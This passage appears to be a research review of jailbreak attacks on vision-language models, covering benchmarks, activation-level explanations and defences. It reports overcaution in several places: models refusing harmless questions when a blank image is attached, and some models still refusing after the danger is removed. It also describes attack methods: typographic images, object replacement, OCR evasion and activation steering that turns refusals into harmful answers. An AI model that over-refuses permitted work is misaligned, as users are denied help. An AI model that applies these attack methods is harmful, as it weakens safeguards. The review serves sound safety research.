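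Hu and colleagues suggest that Claude's score comes from a safety step that processes the input before the model answers. Model size did not explain the differences in scores, since the four InternVL2.5 models, from 2 to 78 billion parameters, scored between 13% and 21% with no clear trend.

These scores measure how cautious a model is, rather than how well it distinguishes harmful image-text pairs from harmless ones. VLSBench contains only pairs that are meant to be harmful, so a model that refused everything would score 100%.

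Removing the image gave mixed results. On a sample of 200 pairs, InternVL2.5-8B's safety rate fell from 17.0% to 12.5% without it, but Qwen2-VL's rose from 16.0% to 29.5%, mostly through outright refusals. Qwen2-VL may have refused because the question was unclear without the image, or because some danger remained in the text. *When Helpers Become Hazards* (2026) introduces a benchmark of everyday risks that also keeps image information out of the text. The pattern was clearer there, with models doing worse without the image, especially on unsafe cases.

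### Safety training on text alone

Hu and colleagues wanted to explain why training on text alone had protected VLMs so well in *Cross-Modal Safety Alignment*. They fine-tuned models on 3,000 text examples, two thirds of them harmful questions with safe replies. They compared these with models fine-tuned on a similar number of image-text examples from Zong and colleagues' VLGuard dataset. The table shows the share of safe responses.

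| Model | Safety training | SafeBench | VLSafe | VLSBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 7B | None added | 50.6% | 25.3% | 6.6% |
| LLaVA-1.5 7B | Text | 96.4% | 99.6% | 14.0% |
| LLaVA-1.5 7B | Images and text | 99.2% | 96.0% | 21.3% |
| Qwen2-VL 7B | None added | 87.2% | 77.5% | 13.8% |
| Qwen2-VL 7B | Text | 98.8% | 99.9% | 67.4% |
| Qwen2-VL 7B | Images and text | 100.0% | 99.2% | 78.4% |

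On the two datasets with leakage, both kinds of training brought the safety rate to at least 96%. On VLSBench, training with images gave a higher safety rate than the other kind, by 7 points on LLaVA-1.5 and 11 on Qwen2-VL. Preference training on 30,000 image-text examples raised LLaVA-1.5's safety rate further, to between 27% and 35%.

But text training also raised Qwen2-VL's VLSBench score by 54 points, even though the danger is not supposed to be apparent from the benchmark's text. The model may have applied what it learned from text to dangers in images, or it may just have become more cautious. Its score on MM-Vet, a test of general ability, fell from 53.8 to 46.5 after text training and to 30.3 after training with images. Some of the gain in safety may therefore have come from giving fewer useful answers.

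Hu and colleagues also tested the trained models on MM-SafetyBench, where the reworded questions leave out the harmful term. The table again gives the share of safe responses.

| Input | LLaVA-1.5 7B, text training | LLaVA-1.5 7B, images and text | Qwen2-VL 7B, text training | Qwen2-VL 7B, images and text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No image | 67.4% | 74.9% | 71.1% | 97.0% |
| Picture | 67.1% | 89.2% | 80.3% | 91.7% |
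| Keyword typography | 62.4% | 95.2% | 74.4% | 96.0% |
| Combined image | 52.9% | 90.9% | 75.4% | 93.3% |

Training with images worked better than training with text for every kind of input. On LLaVA-1.5, its lead grew from 7 points without an image to 22 with a picture and 38 with a combined image, as expected if text training carries over poorly to images. Qwen2-VL does not fit this explanation, because its largest gap, 26 points, was on questions with no image. The two training sets must differ in ways other than the presence of images. For example, Hu and colleagues point out that MM-SafetyBench's questions often use the same phrases about what "the image shows", which the text training data lacks.

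### What leakage means for each text condition

The explicit text condition includes leakage by design. This doesn't undermine Li and colleagues' finding that models complied more often when given a related photograph than when given a blank image, because the text was the same in both cases.

Refusals in this condition are harder to interpret. A high refusal rate shows that the image didn't stop the model from refusing, but it doesn't show that the model would recognise the same danger if only the image revealed it.

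Attacks can also succeed through the text alone. Luo and colleagues ran their text jailbreaks without images on seven language models used in the VLMs they tested. The prompts succeeded 68.7% of the time on average, compared with 50.5% on the VLMs with images.

The implicit text condition avoids this kind of leakage, whether the image is a picture or a printed keyword. But a model could still use a different shortcut if every harmful request has similar wording. For example, it could learn to refuse FigStep's fixed text prompt without reading the list in the image. Hu and colleagues' formula would not detect this shortcut because the prompt is harmless on its own. Sending harmless lists with the same prompt would reveal it, since a model using the shortcut would refuse those too.

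### When the image alone is enough

The opposite shortcut is also possible, where a model can tell which requests are unsafe from the image without reading the text. Zhang, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Unimodal Shortcuts and Joint Scene-Intent Dependence in Vision-Language Safety Representations*, looked for it in five public benchmarks. Their condition for a benchmark that needs both inputs is

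MI(Y; I | T) > 0 and MI(Y; T | I) > 0

Y is the "safe" or "unsafe" label, and MI is mutual information, a measure of how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. The image and the text must each help to predict the label even when the other is known.

The images in all five benchmarks contained a shortcut for telling safe from unsafe examples. In three of the benchmarks, a simple classifier could largely separate the two by colour statistics, without recognising any objects. One of these three, VLGuard, was the source of Hu and colleagues' image-text training data. If their training examples had the same pattern, the models could have learned to refuse a certain style of picture instead of recognising danger.

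Using the same photograph for a harmful and a harmless request stops a probe from telling them apart by the image alone, but can let it do so by the text alone. Zhang and colleagues made 198 such pairs and trained probes on models' internal activations. When Qwen3-VL-8B received the text with a blank grey image, a probe on its activations ranked a harmful request above a harmless one 96% of the time.

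Zhang and colleagues then built 600 groups of test cases in which identifying the unsafe case requires both the text and the image. Each group combines a safe and a hazardous scene with a request to act and a request to describe, and only acting in the hazardous scene is unsafe. A rule based on only the text or only the image can identify the unsafe case in at most half the groups. Probes with access to both succeeded in 95.8% of groups on Qwen3-VL-8B and 93.0% on a smaller model. The activations therefore contain the necessary information, but the study did not test whether the models use it when they answer.

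*EviSafe* (Li and Liu, 2026) removed the source of danger from the text or image and checked whether the model's response changed. Claude Opus 4.6 refused or warned in 77.9% of the original unsafe cases, but in about a quarter of those it still did so after the danger was removed. Doubao-Seed-1.6-Vision recognised only 37.0% of the unsafe cases but almost always answered normally once the danger was removed. A test that counted only refusals would favour Claude and miss its excess caution.

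Li and Liu also asked eleven models to identify the evidence that made each request safe or unsafe. Of 12,459 results, 29.8% had an appropriate response but incomplete or wrong evidence, and only 9.8% had both right. These results are weaker evidence than the edits, because a model can use an image correctly and still explain its answer badly. In addition, GPT-5.4 wrote the reference evidence and judged the answers against it.

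### Models that look safe because they misunderstand

A model can also avoid a harmful answer by failing to understand the request. Liu and colleagues describe three ways this happened on MM-SafetyBench. Some models had overfitted to their training and gave answers with too little detail. Others misread the printed words or misidentified the picture. Still others followed instructions poorly and might describe the image when the user had asked for advice.

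Their separate count of refusals gives the refusal rate (RR):

RR = responses that begin with a refusal ÷ all requests

The remaining share, 1 − ASR − RR, contains the responses that are neither refusals nor unsafe answers. Not all of these are misunderstandings. On legal, financial and health questions, for instance, an answer with suitable warnings counts as safe without being a refusal. The refusal rate also doesn't distinguish refusals caused by the text from those caused by the image, so it doesn't solve the problem of leakage.

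Azulay and colleagues label misunderstandings directly, which helps explain why their riddles worked better as text than as images. The table covers all attempts, not just the best of five.

| Model | Riddle format | Refused | Misunderstood | Partly complied | Complied |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Images | 25.8% | 67.8% | 1.0% | 5.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Text | 37.9% | 37.1% | 2.8% | 22.2% |
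| Qwen3-VL-235B | Images | 12.4% | 70.4% | 0.5% | 16.7% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | Text | 27.1% | 38.1% | 1.0% | 33.8% |

Both models refused image riddles less often than text riddles, even though the image versions produced fewer harmful answers. Excluding attempts in which the model misunderstood the riddle, Qwen3-VL-235B complied with 56% of image riddles and 55% of text riddles, so it seemed to resist the images almost entirely because it failed to solve them. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the corresponding rates were 17% and 35%, so misunderstanding explains only part of the difference. These adjusted rates are approximate because the riddles a model solves may be easier or less harmful than the others.

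Refusals are not always easy to tell apart from misunderstandings either. Of the disagreements between Azulay and colleagues' judges, 31.1% were between those two labels. A model that describes a picture instead of answering may have misunderstood the request, or it may be refusing without saying so.

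## Why adding an image changes the response

Adding an image can also make a model answer a harmful request that it interprets correctly and would refuse without the image. On LLaVA-1.5 and similar models, even a blank image can make a harmful answer more likely, and an image related to the request often increases the likelihood further. The earliest explanation was a conjecture based only on the models' responses. Researchers have since measured how an image changes a model's internal activations and edited them to see whether the response changes.

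### The 2023 conjecture

MM-SafetyBench suggests that a relevant image makes a model draw on what it learned in vision-language training. Because that training had no safety component, the model answers a harmful question as it would any other question about a picture.

This reasoning has three premises. The first is that vision-language training teaches a model to answer but never to refuse. The second is that an input with a matching picture resembles that training more than an input with an unrelated picture does. The third is that habits from that training override the refusals the language model learned earlier. The first premise is true of LLaVA-1.5. The second is plausible, since LLaVA's developers paired each training picture with text about it. The third is harder to defend.

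Results on two models are difficult to reconcile with the conjecture that relevant images trigger habits learned in visual training. MiniGPT-4's language model stays unchanged during that training and so acquires no habits from pictures, yet Li and colleagues found that a related photograph raised the attack success rate far more than a blank image did. On LLaVA-1.5, a blank image produced two thirds of the total increase even though it isn't relevant to any question, so the conjecture could explain at most the remaining third.

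### What any image does

Wei, Li and colleagues report in *Understanding and Defending VLM Jailbreaks via Jailbreak-Related Representation Shift* that adding a blank image raised the attack success rate against LLaVA-1.5-7B on HADES by 28.13%, by which they seem to mean percentage points. Li and colleagues, who created HADES, measured almost exactly the same rise, so the two papers may be reporting the same result.

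A separate experiment shows that the effect comes more from the image's presence than from the information in it. In *Unraveling and Mitigating Safety Alignment Degradation of Vision-Language Models*, Liu, Shang and colleagues (2024) used the 1,110 harmful requests in VLSafe, which come with harmless photographs that the model doesn't need in order to answer. They gave three models each request in five forms. The table shows the share of responses that Llama 3.1 judged unsafe.

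| Model | Request only | Request and caption | Blank image | Photograph with noise | Original photograph |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 7B | 1.9% | 5.5% | 56.9% | 57.2% | 61.5% |
| LLaVA-1.5 13B | 0.7% | 1.3% | 38.5% | 32.9% | 31.8% |
| ShareGPT4V 7B | 4.1% | 5.3% | 52.4% | 55.3% | 57.1% |

A caption hardly changed the rate, although it gives the model much of the same information as the photograph. A blank image, which shows no scene, raised the rate almost as much as the photograph did, or more. The effect was smaller on 330 prompts that were already text jailbreaks, where a blank image raised the smaller LLaVA's rate from 12.7% to 23.9%.

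Liu, Shang and colleagues attribute the change to developers training a VLM's image encoder and language model separately. As a result, they argue, inputs with images produce activations in a different region from text alone. The language model learned to refuse in the text region, and that training doesn't carry over to inputs with images.

Their plots show separate clusters for inputs with and without images, but this alone proves little, because a model can't use an image unless its activations change. An intervention gives better evidence. When they undid the shift that a meaningless image produces for each request, the smaller LLaVA's unsafe rate on the original photographs fell from 61.5% to 3.2%. Something in the shift therefore affects the unsafe rate, though the experiment can't identify which part.

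### The gap between image and text embeddings

If distance from the text region weakens refusals, models with a wider gap between their image and text embeddings (the vectors that represent each) should be less safe. Yang, Stice and colleagues (2025), in *Bootstrapping LLM Robustness for VLM Safety via Reducing the Pretraining Modality Gap*, tested this with a measure called the modality integration rate:

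MIR = log Σ FID(image vectors in layer k, text vectors in layer k)

MIR is based on FID summed over all the layers. FID compares both the averages and the spreads of two sets of vectors, so a higher MIR means a wider gap between them. MIR had a correlation of 0.71 with the rate of unsafe answers on HADES. The gap was already present after the first stage of visual training, and its size then had a correlation of 0.93 with its size after fine-tuning.

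Yang and colleagues call the link to safety strong, but they report a sample of only five models. With so few, two unrelated quantities would show a correlation at least as strong, positive or negative, nearly one time in five. Some of the models were also variants of one another.

They then narrowed the gap directly. While training LLaVA-1.5's connector, they added a penalty for the distance between image and text vectors, and compared the result with the same model trained normally:

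| Test | Text condition | Normal training | Gap narrowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| HADES requests with photographs | Explicit | 68.3% | 52.0% |
| MM-SafetyBench pictures | Implicit | 31.4% | 29.8% |
| MM-SafetyBench keywords | Implicit | 30.4% | 25.9% |
| MM-SafetyBench combined images | Implicit | 36.4% | 36.4% |
| FigStep | Implicit | 59.0% | 58.8% |

The penalty helped most when the text stated the request. Vicuna, the underlying language model, gave unsafe answers to 26.1% of the HADES requests in text alone, so narrowing the gap removed about two fifths of the increase caused by the photographs. The penalty made little difference when the harmful subject was only in the image. ShareGPT4V was a partial exception, as FigStep's rate fell from 46.9% to 35.1%. The gap may help explain why a model complies with a harmful request in the text when any image accompanies it, but it is a poor explanation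 for attacks that move the subject into the image.

### When a blank image increases refusals

All of these models have little or no safety training that uses images. On several newer models, a blank image instead makes refusals more likely. Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *The Uncontrolled Variable*, attached the same blank canvas to 100 harmless questions on sensitive subjects. The refusal rate rose from 12% to 63% on Claude Sonnet 4.6, from 12% to 46% on GPT-4o mini, and from 11% to 34% on Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. It hardly changed on Gemini 2.5 Flash. The canvas also lowered the success rate of harmful requests by 5 to 18 points, though the effect reversed on two open models.

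Adding an image raised Qwen3-VL-8B's refusal rate on harmless questions by 28 to 32 percentage points in three separate runs, as large an effect as in the commercial models. Zhang, Feng and colleagues ran this model themselves with no moderation software around it, so the effect comes from the model. Input length doesn't explain it either. In one test, the model refused 54% of the questions as plain text, 86% with a large canvas, and 54% when they padded the text to the same number of tokens.

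Adding an image can make refusals less or more likely, depending on the model. This is a problem for any explanation that says moving an input away from the region where a model represents text is enough to weaken refusals. Later safety training may have taught some models to treat an image as a sign of risk, although Zhang, Feng and colleagues could not test that from outside the models. Gemini 2.5 Flash refused more often when told there was an attachment, even though nothing was attached, so the cue doesn't have to be visual.

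### Misperception

Zou and colleagues give a more specific account of the failure in older models. A language model can distinguish harmful from harmless text internally, and refuses on that basis. Adding an image moves the activations towards the region where harmless text lies, so the model treats the harmful request as safe and answers it.

They tested this on LLaVA-1.5-7B and MiniGPT-4-7B with 160 harmful questions from MM-SafetyBench and 160 ordinary ones from LLaVA's training data. Each question had three versions, whose images showed a picture, printed words or both. For comparison, they made text-only versions by replacing each image with a caption the tested model wrote. They recorded the activations at the last input token, when the model has processed the whole request but has not started to answer. They then trained a linear probe on each layer's activations to label requests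 as safe or unsafe.

In the middle layers, the probes were about 90% accurate on text. Probes trained and tested on inputs with images were only about 65% accurate, when guessing would give 50%. On inputs with images, probes trained on text classified about 95% of the safe requests as safe, but also about 70% of the unsafe ones.

Zou and colleagues then subtracted the average activation for unsafe text from the average for safe text to get a direction from "unsafe" to "safe". They used cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones, to compare this direction with the shift caused by images. The similarity was above 0.7 for successful attacks and below 0.2 for failed ones. Blank images also moved the activations towards "safe".

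The text prompts in the main comparison were harmless, as in the rest of MM-SafetyBench's implicit condition, so the harm had to come from the image. A low probe score might therefore mean only that the model failed to recognise the subject of the image. The model's own captions partly answer this objection. They contained enough information for the text probes to work, so the model could often describe the danger in words.

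The results also pool pictures, printed words and images that combine the two, so the 70% figure isn't specific to query-related images or typography. A linear probe trained on 128 harmful questions can miss information that the model represents nonlinearly.

A deeper problem is that the "safe" direction reflects both a request's harmlessness and the absence of a refusal. It is the difference between the average activations for safe and unsafe text, and these models answer most safe text but refuse much of the unsafe text. An image that weakened refusals without hiding the harm would therefore also move the activations towards "safe".

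### Recognition without refusal

Wei and colleagues argue for this second possibility. They think the model still recognises that the request is harmful, but the image puts it in a state where this recognition no longer triggers a refusal. They tested this in the explicit text condition to avoid the ambiguities of rewording the request.

They collected 7,290 harmful inputs from HADES and MM-SafetyBench and 3,000 harmless ones from LLaVA's training data, then sorted the harmful ones by whether the model refused or answered. Principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which data vary most, showed three clusters on LLaVA-1.5-7B. The main direction separated harmless from harmful inputs, and the next separated refused requests from answered ones. Linear probes separated the three groups almost perfectly in the middle and later layers. The result was the same on two other open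 models.

Many of the harmful answers also contained warnings, such as a reminder at the end that the act is illegal. Wei and colleagues take these warnings as further evidence that the model recognised the harm.

The warnings are weak evidence. A warning at the end could be a response to the harmful text the model has just written. The keyword list for detecting warnings also includes stock phrases like "it is important to note", which are common in harmless answers.

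The separation between harmless and harmful inputs is also less impressive than it looks. The two groups come from different datasets with different kinds of wording and images, and a probe may have learned those differences. The harmful requests also name their subject in the text, so we would expect the activations to reflect it. The separation between refused and answered requests is more informative because both groups are harmful. Differences in topic may still contribute to it, since models answer nearly all of MM-SafetyBench's questions about legal, financial and health advice.

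*Compositional Unalignment* (Lee, Shu and Xiong, 2026) also supports the general distinction between recognising harm and refusing. It found internal directions that detect harmful image-text combinations almost perfectly but do not control whether the model refuses them.

### Measuring the shift

To connect the image with the refusal, Wei and colleagues needed to separate the part of the representation shift that matters for jailbreaks from the part that carries ordinary visual information. Let h be the activation vector at the last input token in some layer. The shift caused by the image is

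Δh = h(with image) − h(without image)

They then average h over harmful requests that the model answered, and again over harmful requests that it refused. The jailbreak direction d points from the refused average to the answered average and has length 1:

d = (answered average − refused average) ÷ (distance between the averages)

The jailbreak-related shift s is the part of Δh that lies along d:

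s = Δh · d

Real activation vectors have thousands of dimensions, but two are enough for an example. Suppose a request has the activation (1, 2) as text and (4, 6) with a picture. The image has moved it by Δh = (3, 4), a distance of 5. If d = (1, 0), then

s = 3 × 1 + 4 × 0 = 3

and the normalised shift is 3 ÷ 5 = 0.6. The movement of 4 in the other dimension is at right angles to d and could represent something harmless, such as the colours in the picture.

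Normalising the shift makes it comparable across layers, since activations are larger in some layers than in others. The normalised shift was usually above 0.3 for answered harmful requests and below 0.1 for harmless ones. Refused harmful requests had smaller shifts than answered ones, whether the text was explicit or implicit.

### Whether related pictures cause a larger shift

Wei and colleagues used this measure to study relatedness on LLaVA-1.5-7B. In one test, they kept the text the same and added noise to HADES pictures in steps from 25% to 100%, where nothing of the picture remained. Both the shift along d and the attack success rate rose as the noise decreased. Pictures with a printed keyword had the highest values.

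The picture's content therefore affects the response, beyond the effect of including any image at all. But removing noise simultaneously restores the picture's relation to the request, its harmful content and its general clarity, which would also improve in a harmless photograph.

A second, more direct test used HADES, which has five generated pictures for each request. The researchers ranked each request's pictures by their CLIP similarity to the text. Every rank contained the same set of requests, so the wording could not explain a difference between ranks. Pictures more similar to the text produced larger shifts and more harmful answers.

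This is better evidence for the effect of relatedness than the 2023 comparison between relevant search results and random photographs, because all five pictures depict the same request. It still doesn't fully separate relatedness from harm, because HADES's pictures are deliberately harmful, and a picture closer to a harmful request may show more of the harm. A cleaner test would compare a harmless picture of the request's subject with an equally clear picture of an unrelated harm.

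### Changing the activations directly

The tests with pictures show that the shift and the harmful answers increase together. To test whether the shift causes the answers, Wei and colleagues left the image and text alone and changed only the activations. They used combined images in the explicit text condition on LLaVA-1.5-7B, and first removed different amounts of the shift along d:

| Change to the activations | ASR on HADES | ASR on MM-SafetyBench |
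|---|---|---|
| None | 84.9% | 81.4% |
| Half the shift along d removed | 46.2% | 52.5% |
| 80% removed | 20.3% | 19.4% |
| All removed | 12.4% | 11.7% |
| Same amount removed along a random direction | 84.2% | 81.7% |

The random control matters because any large change to a model's activations might disrupt its answers. Here, an equally large change in a random direction had almost no effect.

They also ran the experiment in reverse, pushing the activations along d for harmful requests that the model had refused. A push half the size of the average shift in successful attacks turned 67.7% of the refusals into harmful answers. A push equal to the average shift turned 79.9%, and one 1.5 times as large turned 80.1%. Pushes of the same sizes in a random direction never turned more than 1.6%.

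Together, the two experiments are the strongest evidence for any of the explanations. On LLaVA-1.5, moving along d changes whether the model refuses, even when the input stays the same. But d may not be the only route to a harmful answer, since about a fifth of the refusals remained under the strongest push, and roughly 12% of the attacks still succeeded after the researchers removed the whole shift.

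### Whether the explanation is circular

Researchers derive the direction d from the outcomes it is meant to explain. If they define it as the line from refused requests to answered ones, answered requests will lie further along it on average, whatever the cause, so that finding alone would not explain why the model answered them.

This objection doesn't apply to several results. The researchers evaluated d without the 100 requests they had used to estimate it, or any other version of those requests. A direction estimated on HADES also distinguished answered from refused requests in other datasets. In the middle and later layers, a randomly chosen answered request lies further along d than a randomly chosen refused one more than 85% of the time. Directions estimated from a single type of harm, such as cruelty to animals, worked about as well on other types, so d doesn't only reflect which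 topics the model tends to answer. The definition of d also doesn't guarantee that moving a refused request along d will make the model answer it.

The explanation is still partly circular. Saying that the image moves the model towards its jailbreak state describes the change without explaining why an image causes it. The direction d may also not be specific to images. Earlier work on text-only language models found that a single direction controls much of their refusal behaviour, and d may be roughly that direction reversed. If so, harmless requests would show little shift because the model was never going to refuse them. Comparing d with a refusal direction estimated from text alone would help to test this.

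### Whether the two accounts conflict

Zou and colleagues argue that the model mistakes the request for a safe one, while Wei and colleagues argue that it recognises the harm but fails to refuse. These claims are incompatible as general explanations of how images cause jailbreaks, but the evidence for each comes mostly from a different text condition.

With explicit text, "How do I make [restricted item]?" still names the danger, so the model plausibly represents the harm. With implicit text, misperception is more plausible, because the model may take the subject from the image too weakly or too late to trigger a refusal. Both accounts could be true of the same model.

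The division isn't perfect. Zou and colleagues paired blank images with text that included the captions, so the danger was in the text, but the activations still moved towards "safe". Wei and colleagues found warnings in answers to implicit requests as well, and larger shifts along d when those requests succeeded.

Their direction comes from comparing harmful requests with other harmful requests, so it is less likely to confuse a change in refusal with a change in perceived harm. The blank-image result fits their account at least as well as it fits misperception. The low accuracy of probes trained on images fits misperception better, and remains the best evidence that something is also wrong with how these models represent harm in the implicit condition.

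### Whether pictures and printed words work the same way

If query-related images and typographic attacks succeed through different mechanisms, the jailbreak directions estimated from them should differ. Wei and colleagues estimated nine directions on LLaVA-1.5-7B, one for each combination of three datasets and three kinds of image (pictures, keywords and combined images). In layer 19, every pair of directions had a cosine similarity above 0.7.

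Two random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions would have a similarity close to zero, so 0.7 is high. It suggests that pictures and keywords affect a common part of the process, near the point that determines whether the model refuses. But the two directions aren't close to identical, because at a similarity of 0.7 each has a component at right angles to the other that is about as large as the component they share.

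Some of the similarity is also expected, because within each dataset the pictures and keywords accompany the same explicit requests, and each direction compares the same two outcomes on the same model. The result gives little information about the earlier steps, where the model recognises an object or reads a word. A shared late step would fit the near tie between pictures and keywords on the 2023 models when the text stated the request, since the model then didn't need the image to identify the subject.

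These experiments used only combined images in the implicit condition, so they provide no such comparison there. Gong and colleagues found in that condition that harmful and harmless requests overlap inside the model once typeset, but they did not compare this result with pictures. The evidence for a shared mechanism is therefore limited to explicit text.

### Qwen3-VL

Most of this evidence comes from models released in 2023. In 2026, Azulay and colleagues examined the internal activations of a much newer family, Qwen3-VL, though less thoroughly. They studied their object-replacement attack, in which a harmless object such as a banana replaces a dangerous one. They showed Qwen3-VL-8B 20 original pictures and their edited versions, and asked it to describe the object in one word. At each layer they applied the logit lens, which runs the model's final word-prediction step on an intermediate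 activation to estimate which words that activation makes likely.

With the original pictures, words for the dangerous object rose sharply in the middle and later layers. With the edited pictures, words for the harmless object were stronger at first, but words for the dangerous one remained high in the later layers. Harmless words recovered only near the final layer. In maps of the image, the harmless word was strongest where the object had been replaced, and the dangerous word was strongest on parts of the surrounding scene. The model seems to have inferred the missing object from its context, which the attack relies on it to do.

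For the larger Qwen3-VL-32B, Azulay and colleagues estimated a refusal direction by comparing harmful and harmless prompts. The model's activations aligned with that direction most strongly for harmful text, less for harmful images, and least when a harmless object or word replaced the harmful one. This fits the idea that an image triggers a weaker refusal than equivalent text. But the replacement weakened the alignment even in text, so hiding the harmful subject had an effect separate from that of using an image.

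Azulay and colleagues suggest that the model checks for harm before it has fully processed what the scene implies, but they call their analysis preliminary. For the logit-lens measurement, the model was prompted only for a description, so the result doesn't show what happens when it answers a harmful request. The two measurements come from models of different sizes, and neither included a test of whether changing the activations changes the response.

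The task also affects how Qwen3-VL represents a request. *Visual Grounding Safety in Vision-Language Models* (2026) placed requests on a scale from 0, the average for harmless text prompts, to 1, the average for harmful ones. On Qwen3-VL-8B, harmful requests to locate something in a picture scored closer to 0 than matching questions about the picture. A model may therefore respond differently to the same harmful subject depending on what the user asks it to do with the image.

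The account built on LLaVA-1.5 may not describe the Qwen3-VL family well. Qwen3-VL-8B rarely gave harmful answers to explicit requests, so there are few jailbreaks from which to estimate d, and adding a blank canvas makes the model more cautious. The larger Qwen3-VL model was much more vulnerable when only the image supplied the subject. The remaining weakness in newer models may therefore be mainly that a harmful subject in an image triggers refusal too weakly, which is closer to misperception than to the effect of adding any image to an explicit request.

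Model size is another limit. Zou and colleagues ran their probes on two 7-billion-parameter models, and Wei and colleagues measured d on models of up to 19 billion parameters. All of these methods require access to a model's activations, so outside researchers can't use them on GPT-5.2 or Claude Haiku 4.5.

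## Which defences work against which attack

A defence can act on the image, the text prompt, the model's activations or the finished answer, and where it acts largely determines which attacks it can stop. For example, software that reads words in images can't catch a photograph of [restricted item], but a filter that checks the answer can work however the request arrived. Unlike safety training on text or on image-text pairs, all the defences below can be added to an existing model without retraining it.

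### Reading the words in the image

OCR software can extract the heading from FigStep's image so that an ordinary text filter can check it. When Gong and colleagues tested this, an open-source OCR program recognised the text in 89.0% of the images, but Llama 2 Chat flagged only 40% of the extracted text as harmful, and OpenAI's moderation tool only 30%. If those percentages refer to the text that the program recognised, the two steps together would have caught about 36% of the attacks with Llama 2 Chat and 27% with OpenAI's tool.

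Some of the misses are unsurprising, because three of FigStep's ten topics are legal, financial and health advice, and a heading about choosing investments doesn't look toxic. But a filter that missed only the headings on these three topics would still have flagged 70% of all headings, so the two filters must also have missed many on more harmful topics.

Attackers can also make the words harder for OCR software to extract. With the same automated judge, one such version of FigStep succeeded on 64% of questions on LLaVA-1.5 (72% for the ordinary version), 68% on MiniGPT-4 (72%) and 52% on CogVLM (64%). On GPT-4V, for which OpenAI had described an OCR tool, a different version raised the success rate from 34% to 70%. The tool may therefore have stopped many ordinary attacks but not an attacker who planned for it.

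Keyword typography is harder for a filter to detect because the image contains only the item's name, which could also appear in a harmless photograph of a museum label. To recognise the request, the filter would have to combine the extracted name with the text prompt. A query-related image contains no words, so detecting the attack requires a model that can recognise the object and judge it together with the question.

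Gong and colleagues also tried adding visible random noise to the images. This lowered FigStep's success rate by four points on MiniGPT-4 and six on CogVLM, but did not lower it on LLaVA-1.5, probably because the letters were large and had high contrast. With the noise, each model correctly answered one or two fewer of 30 harmless questions about images.

### Telling the model to check

A safety prompt is an instruction to the model to check for harm before it answers. It can work against both query-related images and typographic attacks because the model does the checking, but only if the model recognises the danger and follows the instruction.

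Liu and colleagues put a short instruction before each MM-SafetyBench question, telling the model to refuse unsafe questions and explain why. On a small, 168-question version of the benchmark, the instruction cut the attack success rate against the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5 from 77.3% to 15.7%. It helped other models less, which Liu and colleagues attribute to those models being worse at following instructions.

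LLaVA-1.5 improved partly because it handled requests for ordinary advice differently. About two fifths of the 168 questions come from the five political and professional scenarios, where nearly all the undefended model's answers count as unsafe. For the overall rate of unsafe answers to fall to 15.7%, the rate in those scenarios must have fallen to about 40% or less. So at least about a third of the improvement must have come from LLaVA-1.5 declining to answer questions about politics, law, money and health, or adding warnings to its answers.

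Gong and colleagues had less success with a prompt that told the model to check the image for harmful written instructions. FigStep's success rate fell from 90% to 80% on MiniGPT-4 and from 82% to 64% on CogVLM, but stayed at 92% on the larger LLaVA-1.5. This shows that a prompt aimed specifically at printed words can fail on a model that reads them well. It doesn't show that safety prompts generally work worse against FigStep, because the two groups used different prompts and Gong and colleagues counted the best of five attempts.

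AdaShield, the defence by Wang and colleagues, uses a more detailed prompt. The static version puts the same hand-written text before every question, telling the model to check the image and the question step by step, refuse if either is unsafe, and otherwise answer normally. In the adaptive version, another language model repeatedly rewrites this prompt using a small set of harmful examples. *Steering Multimodal Large Language Models Decoding for Context-Aware Safety* (2025) explains that this produces a pool of prompts for different kinds of attack, from which the system chooses the best match for each input. *MTMCS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark that includes AdaShield among its defences, reports that the system can leave the prompt out if an input isn't similar enough to any known attack. This is meant to prevent needless refusals.

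Weng and colleagues tested static and adaptive versions of the defence prompt on MM-SafetyBench's combined images, and both did well. On LLaVA-1.5, the static prompt lowered the attack success rate (ASR) from 27.0% to 1.5%, and the adaptive one lowered it to 0.6%. Across six open models, the ASR averaged 3.5% with the static prompt and 2.0% with the adaptive one. The adaptive prompt did worse on LLaVA-1.6, where the ASR was 2.9%, compared with 0.5% for the static prompt.

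### Replacing the image with a caption

ECSO ("Eyes Closed, Safety On") has the model answer the request as usual and then judge whether its answer is safe. If not, the model writes a caption for the image and answers again from the question and caption alone. Captioning turns both a photograph of [restricted item] and an image of its printed name into text, so the language model's existing refusals can apply to either.

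These refusals also limit what ECSO can achieve. When the text prompt already asks "How do I make [restricted item]?", the caption adds little, and removing the image mostly returns the model to its text-only behaviour. A model that answers the question as text alone will probably still answer it with ECSO.

Captions also leave out details, so a user who asks about the colour of a wire or the arrangement of parts in a machine may get a worse answer if the model receives only the caption. ECSO's first step is meant to limit this loss by keeping the image whenever the original answer looks safe.

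### Correcting the activations

Three other defences change the model's activations while it processes a request. Each removes some of the representation shift that the image causes, but they differ in what they subtract:

- **CMRM**, by Liu, Shang and colleagues, subtracts the whole shift that a blank or otherwise meaningless image would cause with the same text.
- **ShiftDC**, by Zou and colleagues, compares the image with a caption of it. It subtracts only the part of that difference along a direction from "unsafe" to "safe", estimated from text.
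- **JRS-Rem**, by Wei and colleagues, compares the input with the same text without an image. It subtracts only the part of the shift along the jailbreak direction, and only if the normalised shift is above 0.2.

In the earlier two-dimensional example, a request had the activation (1, 2) as text and (4, 6) with a picture, and the jailbreak direction was (1, 0). The normalised shift was 0.6, above the threshold, so JRS-Rem subtracts (3, 0) and leaves (1, 6). The first number returns to its value without the picture, while the second keeps the change that may carry ordinary visual information.

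To compare the other two methods, suppose the same text has the activation (3, 3) with a blank image and (2, 4) with a caption. Suppose also that ShiftDC's direction is (1, 0), although in a real model it would differ from the jailbreak direction.

| Method | Shift it measures | What it subtracts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| CMRM | (3, 3) − (1, 2) = (2, 1) | (2, 1) | (2, 5) |
| ShiftDC | (4, 6) − (2, 4) = (2, 2) | (2, 0) | (2, 6) |
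| JRS-Rem | (4, 6) − (1, 2) = (3, 4) | (3, 0) | (1, 6) |

CMRM removes some visual information along with the harmful effect, and it can't remove an effect that only this picture causes. ShiftDC removes less than JRS-Rem here because the caption has already moved the activation part of the way. The order could change with other numbers.

None of these methods has to distinguish pictures from words, so they can work against either kind of attack if the image changes the model's activations in a way the method can detect.

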